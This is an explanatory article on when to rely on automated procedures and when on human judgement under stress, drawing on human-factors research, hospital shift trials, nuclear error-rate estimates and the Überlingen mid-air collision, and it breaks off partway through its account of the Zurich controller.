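# Automated procedures and human judgement under stress: when to rely on each

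## How automated procedures and human judgement differ

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that would otherwise need a person's attention. Hospitals, airlines, armies, courts and software companies all use it alongside people, but automated procedures and people fail in different ways. An infusion pump programmed to deliver five millilitres an hour does so day and night, even if the patient's condition has changed so much that the dose is now dangerous. A nurse in the fourteenth hour of a shift has to decide what to do about that patient, and may see the problem at once or misread the chart.

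An automated procedure is a system that senses specified inputs and carries out a specified response in the same way each time. Its design conditions are the situations for which its makers specified and tested it. People can also improvise, which means choosing an action that no written or programmed procedure prescribes for the situation. Fatigue, hurry and fear raise a person's error rate, as measurements on hospital doctors show, but do not change how a program runs. Most organisations therefore try to combine the two by running the automated procedure with someone able to monitor, correct or stop it, an arrangement known as human oversight. An override occurs when that person's decision replaces what the system recommended or was doing.

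### Following a rule, being automated, being reliable

Following a rule, being automated and being reliable are separate properties, though arguments about people and machines often treat them as one. A surgical team reading through a checklist follows a rule without a machine, and may skip a line on a bad night. A smoke detector is automated and follows its rule exactly, but one above a toaster is unreliable because most of its alarms are nuisance activations, which are automatic warnings or interventions that nobody needed.

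Reliability also means little unless we state which situations it covers. An automated procedure can be almost faultless in the conditions it was designed for and wrong every time outside them.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, are automated but may improvise, so they lack the consistency that makes an infusion pump predictable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work across different uses without step-by-step instructions. Testing before release cannot cover everything either.

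### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) named six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day and five in which the machines surpassed people. Researchers still call this comparison the Fitts list, after Paul Fitts, the Ohio State University psychologist who led the group of ten psychologists behind it. The group was advising the American body planning a new air traffic control system on which jobs to leave to people.

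| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
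| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Measurements supported some of this. Experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. The group admitted that other statements in the report were little better than informed opinion.

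The entries on improvisation and judgement matter most in unfamiliar situations. A machine of 1951 would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency could still draw on similar cases, including some they had only heard about. The group warned that it could not foresee what later machines would do. The left-hand column is now badly out of date, much more so than the right-hand one, because software now recognises patterns and generalises from examples, and AI agents improvise.

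Fitts and colleagues had little evidence about stress. They described people as notoriously variable under extreme stress, with some breaking down completely and others performing creditably in very bad conditions. Automatic telephone exchanges had also failed altogether under the flood of calls during disasters, when people who knew the work believed human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that this held in general but thought it worth investigating. The example is a reason not to treat overload as a purely human weakness.

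The group was firmer about monitoring, concluding that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. People who are inactive for long stretches become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a person who has not followed the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions about it in an emergency. The group said equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already divided the work this way, with staff moving the traffic and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions, whereas much of today's human oversight has people monitoring machines.

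### Levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each ability entirely to either people or machines. Later researchers divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). A designer can automate any of these stages, fully or partly. Scales of automation have up to ten levels, but four cover most arrangements: the system advises, acts with a person's consent, acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts alone.

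Manzey and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which shows how the levels of automation differ within one job. In normal operation, the system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within range on its own. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, one version of the software displays a diagnosis, and another also recommends actions. With both versions, the operator carries out the work. A third version handles the whole fault once the operator confirms its diagnosis and plan. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Lorenz and colleagues tested software that acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time.

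The levels differ most when the person does nothing. If the operator is asleep or overwhelmed, a system that requires consent will not act, while one that acts unless vetoed will proceed. Which is safer depends on whether delay or wrong action does more harm. In the veto experiment, operators spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses at the higher level, but time pressure and practice also differed between the groups, so the result is hard to interpret.

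Human consent is a weaker check when an automated system escalates many decisions, because a person who receives one request after another examines each less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe this approval fatigue among users of AI agents, who approve prompt after prompt just to keep the work moving.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support for doing them. Operators must also monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. Automation can make the difficult parts of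 the job harder by removing the easy parts.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with as few actions as possible, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the system may be a novice again when they have to take over. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so running it takes more skill than on an ordinary day.

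The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has to decide without that preparation, on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory studies found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

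Her hardest problem concerns decisions that a computer makes faster than a person and from more data. The operator cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable, although the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate for the job. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, raises the same difficulty about weapons. Once software has cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours to minutes or seconds, a human with the final decision may have little real control.

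Written procedures, however good, cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She still wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds, and she would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but were less effective under it. Her short paper argues from other people's experiments and gives no figure for how fast skill fades.

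Human-factors engineers tend to treat variability in what people do as a liability to eliminate or control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the engineers' usual remedies would work without it. The two positions are compatible, because the freedom to depart from a procedure allows people both to make mistakes and to correct them. A designer who removes that freedom to prevent mistakes also prevents the corrections.

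### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting it wrong

Whether a person intervenes depends partly on what they think of the machine. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which means acting on the system's output or actions, or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust a program but follow it because the queue is long. A survey of attitudes is therefore a poor measure of what people will do under stress.

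Over-reliance, which researchers call misuse, is following automation when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept following the ship's automated navigation after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Under-reliance, or disuse, is rejecting automation when it is right. Some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

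Lee and See's remedy is to match trust to what the system can do, which they call calibration. They add that trust should also be specific. A navigator may have good reason to trust a system in open water but none after it loses its satellite signal, so one general level of trust will be wrong in one of those cases.

Workload also affects how much people rely on automation. Bainbridge quotes an observation from the early 1970s that operators let a computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Another study in her paper suggested that automatic help is best used at higher workloads. If both findings hold generally, people under pressure tend to override automation when it would help them most.

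Two further terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked both to attention, because in each case the person stops looking at other sources. Later experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that people accept wrong suggestions because they fail to check the other evidence, check it but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Telling people to check the evidence does little to prevent the last of these errors. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

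### An invented example

All the numbers that follow are made up. Suppose that 2% of situations fall outside a machine's design conditions. The machine errs in 0.1% of the cases inside them and in every case outside. A rested person errs in 1% of cases inside and 20% outside, and a tired person in 5% and 50%. If *q* is the share of cases outside, the total error rate is (1 − *q*) × the error rate inside + *q* × the error rate outside. Over 10,000 situations, 200 of them outside, the errors come to this:

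| Who decides | Errors inside | Errors outside | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Rested person alone | 98 | 40 | 1.4% |
| Tired person alone | 490 | 100 | 5.9% |
| Machine inside, tired person outside | 10 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Machine inside, rested person outside | 10 | 40 | 0.5% |

The machine fails in every unfamiliar case but still makes far fewer errors overall than the tired person, because familiar cases are so common. At these error rates, it makes fewer errors than the tired person until about 8.9% of situations fall outside its design conditions, and fewer than the rested person only while that share stays below about 1.1%. The table counts all errors equally. If errors within the design conditions cause delays and errors outside them cause crashes, the machine alone is the worst choice, with twice as many crashes as the tired person.

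Dividing the work helps even when the person is tired, provided the machine detects the cases it cannot handle. Every such case it misses becomes an error, and it has to detect about 72% of these cases before the machine and the tired person together do better than a rested person alone. If the machine also unnecessarily refers a tenth of the familiar cases to the tired person, the total error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.6%.

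Bainbridge's argument suggests that the 50% error rate could be higher, because someone who sees only those 200 cases in 10,000 gets little practice. If the error rate on those cases rises above about 64%, a rested person working without the machine does better.

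## Doctors on long shifts: fatigue, stress and error rates

That example used invented error rates, but researchers have measured real ones in hospitals, where doctors in training often work for 24 hours or more at a stretch. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. The trial ran in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work of a unit and each stayed overnight every third night. They could be on duty for up to 34 hours at a time, and their scheduled week averaged 77 to 81 hours. The alternative schedule added a fourth intern and split the long shift between two interns, limiting continuous work to about 16 hours and the week to between 60 and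 63 hours.

Every intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the pairing of schedule and unit was random. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors, while nurses searched the patients' charts. Two doctors who did not know the schedule then classified each incident. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

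Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one, so the rate was 36% higher on the long shifts. The raw counts, 176 and 91, differ more because the traditional schedule covered more patient-days. Diagnostic errors showed the largest difference, with a rate 5.6 times as high on the traditional schedule, but that ratio is based on only 24 errors on the traditional schedule and three on the shorter one. A later review, *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, mistakenly applies the 5.6-fold figure to errors of all kinds.

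The evidence that the shorter shifts prevented injuries is weaker. Interns caused 20.9 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 16.5 on the shorter ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the rates for the units as a whole were almost identical. The trial was far too small to settle the question. Other staff also caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. In one case an intern ordered a drip at ten times the right rate, and a nurse stopped it. Tired interns made these errors even though the hospital already had computerised ordering and clinical pharmacists.

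### More sleep, more errors

ROSTERS, a much larger trial by a team that included three of the same researchers, had the opposite result. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) studied six American pediatric intensive care units. The doctors were residents (doctors in specialist training) in their second year or later. Each unit took four months to settle into one schedule and collected data for the next eight, then did the same with the other schedule. The researchers randomized the order. The shorter schedule typically gave residents a night shift, about 24 hours off and then two or three day shifts, with no shift over 16 hours.

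| | 2004 trial | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2, in one hospital | 6, across the United States |
| Patient-days | 2,203 | 38,821 |
| Serious errors on long shifts | 176 (136.0 per 1,000 patient-days) | 1,268 (79.0) |
| Serious errors on shorter shifts | 91 (100.1) | 1,723 (97.1) |
| Patients per doctor on shorter shifts | Kept constant by adding an intern | Rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |

The raw error rate in ROSTERS was 23% higher on the shorter shifts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between sites and periods, the increase was 53% (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). But the results varied widely among the six sites. Errors rose at three, in one case almost sixfold, stayed about the same at two, and fell by roughly three-quarters at the other.

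Residents made more mistakes on the shorter shifts, but tiredness does not explain the increase, because they slept nearly four hours more a week than on the long schedule. They were also more alert. In *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians*, Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues gave 294 of the residents a ten-minute test of reactions to signals that appear at random. The residents took half a second or more to respond an average of 6.8 times per test on the long schedule and 2.9 times on the shorter one.

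The most likely explanation is staffing. In 2004 the researchers added a fourth intern, but in ROSTERS each hospital arranged its own staffing and the number of patients per resident went up. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, residents at one site had four or five patients each before the trial, and residents at another had ten. Errors rose at the three sites where residents already had the most patients and fell at the site where they had the fewest.

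Landrigan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the schedule from that of workload statistically. When they adjusted for patients per resident, the shorter schedule appeared to cut errors by 46%, but the result depended heavily on how they entered workload into the model. When they grouped sites into quarters by workload, the reduction was 26%, and when they used thirds, errors increased by 32%. They had only one average workload figure for each site on each schedule, twelve in all, and workload rose at every site when the schedule changed. Rahman and colleagues report a 52% reduction after a similar adjustment, but they used data from the same trial, so this is not independent confirmation. Workload probably explains much of the increase in errors, but the trial can't show how much safer the shorter shifts would have been with enough staff.

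Patient handoffs are another possible cause. Doctors on shorter shifts hand patients over more often, and information can get lost each time. To limit this, the 2004 trial included an hour's overlap in the evening and a computer template for the notes. Interns never fully adopted the template, and some on the night shift knew little about patients who had arrived that day, yet errors still fell. In ROSTERS, evening handoffs increased at all six sites, but only three did worse. Handoffs alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though bad ones may have contributed at some sites.

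Two other large trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, found no change in patient deaths when hospitals limited shifts. Neither prescribed how hospitals should rearrange the work, so they provide little evidence about any particular schedule. Surveys, however, have linked longer hours to more errors. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* cites a study that followed more than 4,800 senior residents over eight years, in which self-reported errors became more common above 48 hours a week and the risk doubled above 60. Residents who worked longer hours may also have differed in other ways that affected how many errors they made or reported.

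### Why tired people miss things

Alertness depends mainly on how long someone has been awake and on the body clock. The pressure to sleep builds through the waking day. The body clock counteracts it until late evening, after which alertness falls to its lowest point in the early hours of the morning. A doctor who started at 7 a.m. and is still working at 4 a.m. is affected by both long wakefulness and the body clock. A nap helps only partly, since people think slowly for a while after waking from deep sleep.

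Tired people respond normally much of the time but occasionally respond very late or not at all. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, average reaction time was 18% longer on the long schedule, while the slowest tenth of responses were 34% longer. A tired doctor may therefore do well on a brief check and miss something important ten minutes later.

Lapses of this kind are the best-established effect of sleep loss. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Julian Lim and David Dinges found large effects on simple attention but only a small effect on the accuracy of reasoning, which could have been due to chance. Slower reactions are therefore poor evidence that tired judges, for example, make harsher decisions. Diagnosis suffered most in the 2004 hospital trial, but the examples of diagnostic errors that Landrigan and colleagues give are mostly oversights, not failures of difficult reasoning. One intern did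 not examine a patient's back and so missed the rash of Lyme disease, and another left blood results unread for 36 hours.

The size of the effect on medical errors is much less certain. In ROSTERS, each additional lapse on the reaction test was associated with about 1% more serious errors. At that rate, the improvement of roughly four lapses per test would mean only about 4% fewer serious errors, and extra patients could easily outweigh that gain. Results from other trials are mixed on whether shorter shifts even leave doctors less tired. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, lists randomised trials that found better sleep or attention and others that found no difference in fatigue or alertness.

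Many doctors are also short of sleep for weeks at a time. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment in which healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for 14 nights, while another group had no sleep for three nights. Lapses increased day after day in the four- and six-hour groups. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group's performance fell to the level seen after one sleepless night. Only the four-hour group's fell to the level seen after two, and it did so on two of the three tasks. People often cite the study incorrectly as showing that six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

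The volunteers hardly noticed their decline. Their ratings of their sleepiness rose at first and then levelled off, while their performance kept getting worse. Asking tired doctors whether they are fit to carry on is therefore a weak safeguard. A fixed limit on hours does not depend on their answer, but it treats everyone alike, even though some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) found that these differences persist when the same people lose sleep again.

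Experiments have produced different results on how steadily the decline continues. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes 66 volunteers who spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses rose throughout the week in the three-hour group, but in the five- and seven-hour groups reaction speed fell and then levelled off. Three nights of eight hours in bed did not bring those two groups back to normal.

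The best-known way to describe sleep loss is to compare it with drinking. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid had 40 people do a hand-eye tracking task while staying awake for 28 hours, and another time while drinking alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and after 24 hours about as badly as with 0.10%, which is above the legal limit for driving in most countries. The comparison conveys the size of the effect on that task, but it does not mean that a doctor after a night on call makes the same mistakes as a drunk one.

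### Acute stress

Fatigue builds up over hours or weeks, whereas acute stress is the body's response to an immediate threat and begins within seconds. One of its well-documented effects is narrowed attention. In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and told them that they were being taken to the equivalent of 60 feet under water, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers performed the main task as well as a comparison group did but missed more of the lights at the edge of their vision. Narrowed attention is harmless if people are focused on the right task, but it is dangerous when they need information from elsewhere to notice a mistake.

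In 2016, Grant Shields and colleagues combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that acute stress also impaired working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while using them, and made it harder to switch between ways of thinking. But people under stress were, if anything, slightly better at stopping themselves from making an automatic movement.

The evidence that stress makes people fall back on habit is less settled. Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf (2009) stressed some volunteers by having them hold a hand in ice water while being watched and filmed, then taught all the volunteers which choices earned which of two foods. Everyone then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Unstressed volunteers stopped making the choice that led to that food, but stressed volunteers kept making it. Tom Smeets and colleagues found in 2019 that the effect depended on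 how strongly a person's stress hormones responded.

Ice water is also a milder stressor than an engine fire, and researchers cannot ethically expose people to real danger. If the laboratory findings carry over, stress does most harm to improvisation, which requires someone to notice unexpected information, keep it in mind and give up the usual response. A drilled emergency procedure requires less of this. Falling back on habit may even help when the habit is the right response, but it makes things worse when the situation only looks like the one in the drill.

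### What experience changes

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts instead, beginning in the 1980s with interviews of fire commanders about difficult fires. The commanders usually considered only one option, although Klein had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise the type of fire from past experience and so know what to expect and what to do. The commander then imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if something seemed likely to go wrong, and moved to another plan only if the first could not be fixed. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

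Recognizing a familiar pattern needs much less working memory than comparing options, so it should hold up better under pressure. Chess offers some support. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall found that very fast games reduced the quality of strong players' moves less than weaker players'. But the protection is only partial, as Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst showed in 2003 that even grandmasters make more serious blunders in rapid games than in slow ones.

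Recognition can feel just as convincing when it is wrong. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, worked with Klein for years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and intensive care nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not, however experienced they are.

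Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. They retell the story of a physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease.

The two conditions help decide when an expert should override a procedure. An unusual emergency may still contain familiar cues, as when a commander faces a new building but knows how fire moves through a floor. If the cues are new, even an experienced expert may be confident and wrong. Kahneman and Klein also thought that simple formulas often beat experts where cues are weak, because a formula uses those cues consistently.

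Neither condition covers tiredness. An experienced doctor who has been awake all night still knows the signs that a patient is deteriorating, but has to be paying attention to notice them. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* summarises a meta-analysis of 60 studies, which found that sleep loss impaired resident doctors less than other people. Training may protect them, or the residents may have been short of sleep even when researchers tested them as rested, which would make the effect of sleep loss look smaller.

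### Putting numbers on stress and fatigue

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear accident need an error rate for the operators as well as for the pumps and valves. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a basic probability of error: 0.01 for a diagnosis, which includes any decision, and 0.001 for an action such as operating a switch. The analyst multiplies it by a number for each of eight factors. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method’s Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values, and these are some of them:

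| Factor | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Available time | Extra | 0.1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action |
| Controls and displays | Poor | 10 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 |

If there isn't enough time, or the operator is unfit for duty, the method treats an error as certain.

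Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault under extreme stress and with barely enough time. The probability of error is 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5. If the operator is also tired, multiplying by another 5 gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. The 2005 manual therefore prescribes a correction when three or more factors are adverse. With *p* for the basic probability and *M* for the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is

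*pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1)

Here *M* is 5 × 10 × 5 = 250, so the result is 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. Fatigue raises the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to 72%. For a simple action in the same conditions, the corrected figure is about 0.20. The result can never exceed 1 because the formula multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it) by *M*.

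Because the correction starts only at the third adverse factor, adding that factor can lower the estimated probability of error, which is absurd. Barely adequate time and poor displays give 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, or certain error. Adding high stress triggers the correction and reduces the estimate to 0.67.

The multipliers have a weak basis. Their developers took many of them from an older handbook, THERP, and filled the gaps with expert judgement. Boring and Blackman write that there was little evidence for separate levels of fitness for duty, so the first version used a single, deliberately cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit. The 1999 revision instead treated an error by an unfit operator as certain. It also added the milder level, degraded fitness, with a multiplier of 5, slightly above the value in another method. THERP noted that data on extreme stress were scarce. It put the chance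 of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, five times the figure that SPAR-H gives for stress alone.

No one has established that the factors multiply, either. Someone with too little time is usually also stressed, so an analyst who enters both factors may count the same problem twice. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the method does not guarantee valid estimates and advise analysts to check the results against a plant's own history.

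The hospital trials offer only a rough comparison for SPAR-H's fatigue multiplier. In the 2004 trial, the long schedule raised serious errors by a factor of 1.36 overall and serious diagnostic errors by a factor of 5.6, though the diagnostic figure is based on only 27 errors. Interns on the shorter schedule were still short of sleep, so a comparison with fully rested doctors might have produced larger ratios. SPAR-H applies a factor of 5 to both diagnosis and action, although laboratory work suggests that the effect of sleep loss varies greatly with the task.

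## The Überlingen collision: machine and controller disagree

Two aircraft collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, late on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. Time was again short, and one crew also received opposite instructions from an automated system and an air traffic controller. That crew was flying a Tupolev Tu-154M from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The other aircraft, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo in Italy to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and the air traffic centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

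Each aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, it announces a manoeuvre that the pilots must fly themselves.

### The last fifty seconds

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the sequence from flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS computer. These times come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

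| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting to descend. |
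| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asks. |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
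| 22 | TCAS announces "increase descent" in the Boeing, and its captain complies. |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot objects again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

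The copilot who objected had no duties on this flight and was sitting behind the commander. The commander was flying under the supervision of the instructor, the airline's chief pilot. The instructor kept to his decision when the copilot questioned it, and nobody else in the cockpit took up the copilot's objections. The BFU thought the pilot who pulled on the controls 30 seconds before impact was probably just moderating a descent he had begun abruptly, although the pull looks like hesitation.

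The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision. This did not help, because at night and at that height pilots have no reference for judging another aircraft's altitude or course. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second, so even eight seconds before impact each looked only slightly larger than a full moon.

### How TCAS works

TCAS works independently of ground radar and controllers. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to an interrogation signal. TCAS repeatedly sends this signal to nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS compares successive replies to work out how fast the two aircraft are approaching each other and whether either is climbing or descending.

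It then estimates the time left until they are closest:

*time to closest approach* = *distance* / *closing speed*

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before closest approach, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Over Überlingen the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. They were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and 7.11 at the resolution advisory, which corresponds to 50 and 36 seconds.

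When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The software avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude, and the Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so the Boeing's crew received "descend".

The designers assumed that a pilot would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute. They also expected pilots to do this without consulting the controller and to report it once they had time, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

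### Why it was worse for one crew to obey than neither

A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose that both aircraft start at the same height, and that a crew that manoeuvres begins five seconds after the advisory and immediately reaches 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. In the remaining 31 seconds its aircraft moves 775 feet up or down. The vertical distance between the two as they pass is then:

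| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev stays level | Tupolev descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing descends** | 1,550 feet | 775 feet | 0 |
| **Boeing stays level** | 775 feet | 0 | 775 feet |

If one crew obeys its advisory and the other stays level, the aircraft still miss each other. They collide if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its advisory, because both aircraft then climb or both descend.

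Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended on the controller's order. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below that height by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing. The BFU agrees that the order, although late, would have prevented the accident if TCAS had not reacted. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran simulations and found that the TCAS advice, which was incompatible with the controller's order, would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed it.

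The Boeing's captain could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev to descend, because both crews were on the same radio frequency. In a dissenting statement in the investigation report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew "had a real possibility to avoid collision". The BFU concluded that the crew had reacted correctly. The advisory to descend sounded in the Boeing's cockpit during the last second of the controller's first order, and the captain was handling the emergency alone because the copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory. A pilot who disregarded the advisory because of an overheard radio call would also have been gambling on what the Tupolev's crew would do.

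The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way. To prevent the advice from changing back and forth, the software did this only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same rate, with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS never reversed its advice. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it reversed the advice early enough to prevent the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new instruction. An improved reversal function became part of TCAS version 7.1, which Europe has required on airliners since December 2015.

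### The controller in Zurich

The controller gave his order 43 seconds before impact, but he needed to give it at least 103 seconds before to separate the aircraft properly at a normal rate of descent. Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest at about 11:15 p.m. local time, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was covering all of Zurich's airspace when a delayed Airbus unexpectedly needed guidance into Friedrichshafen airport. He handled it from a second workstation beside the first, with its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale, and moved between the two on his chair.

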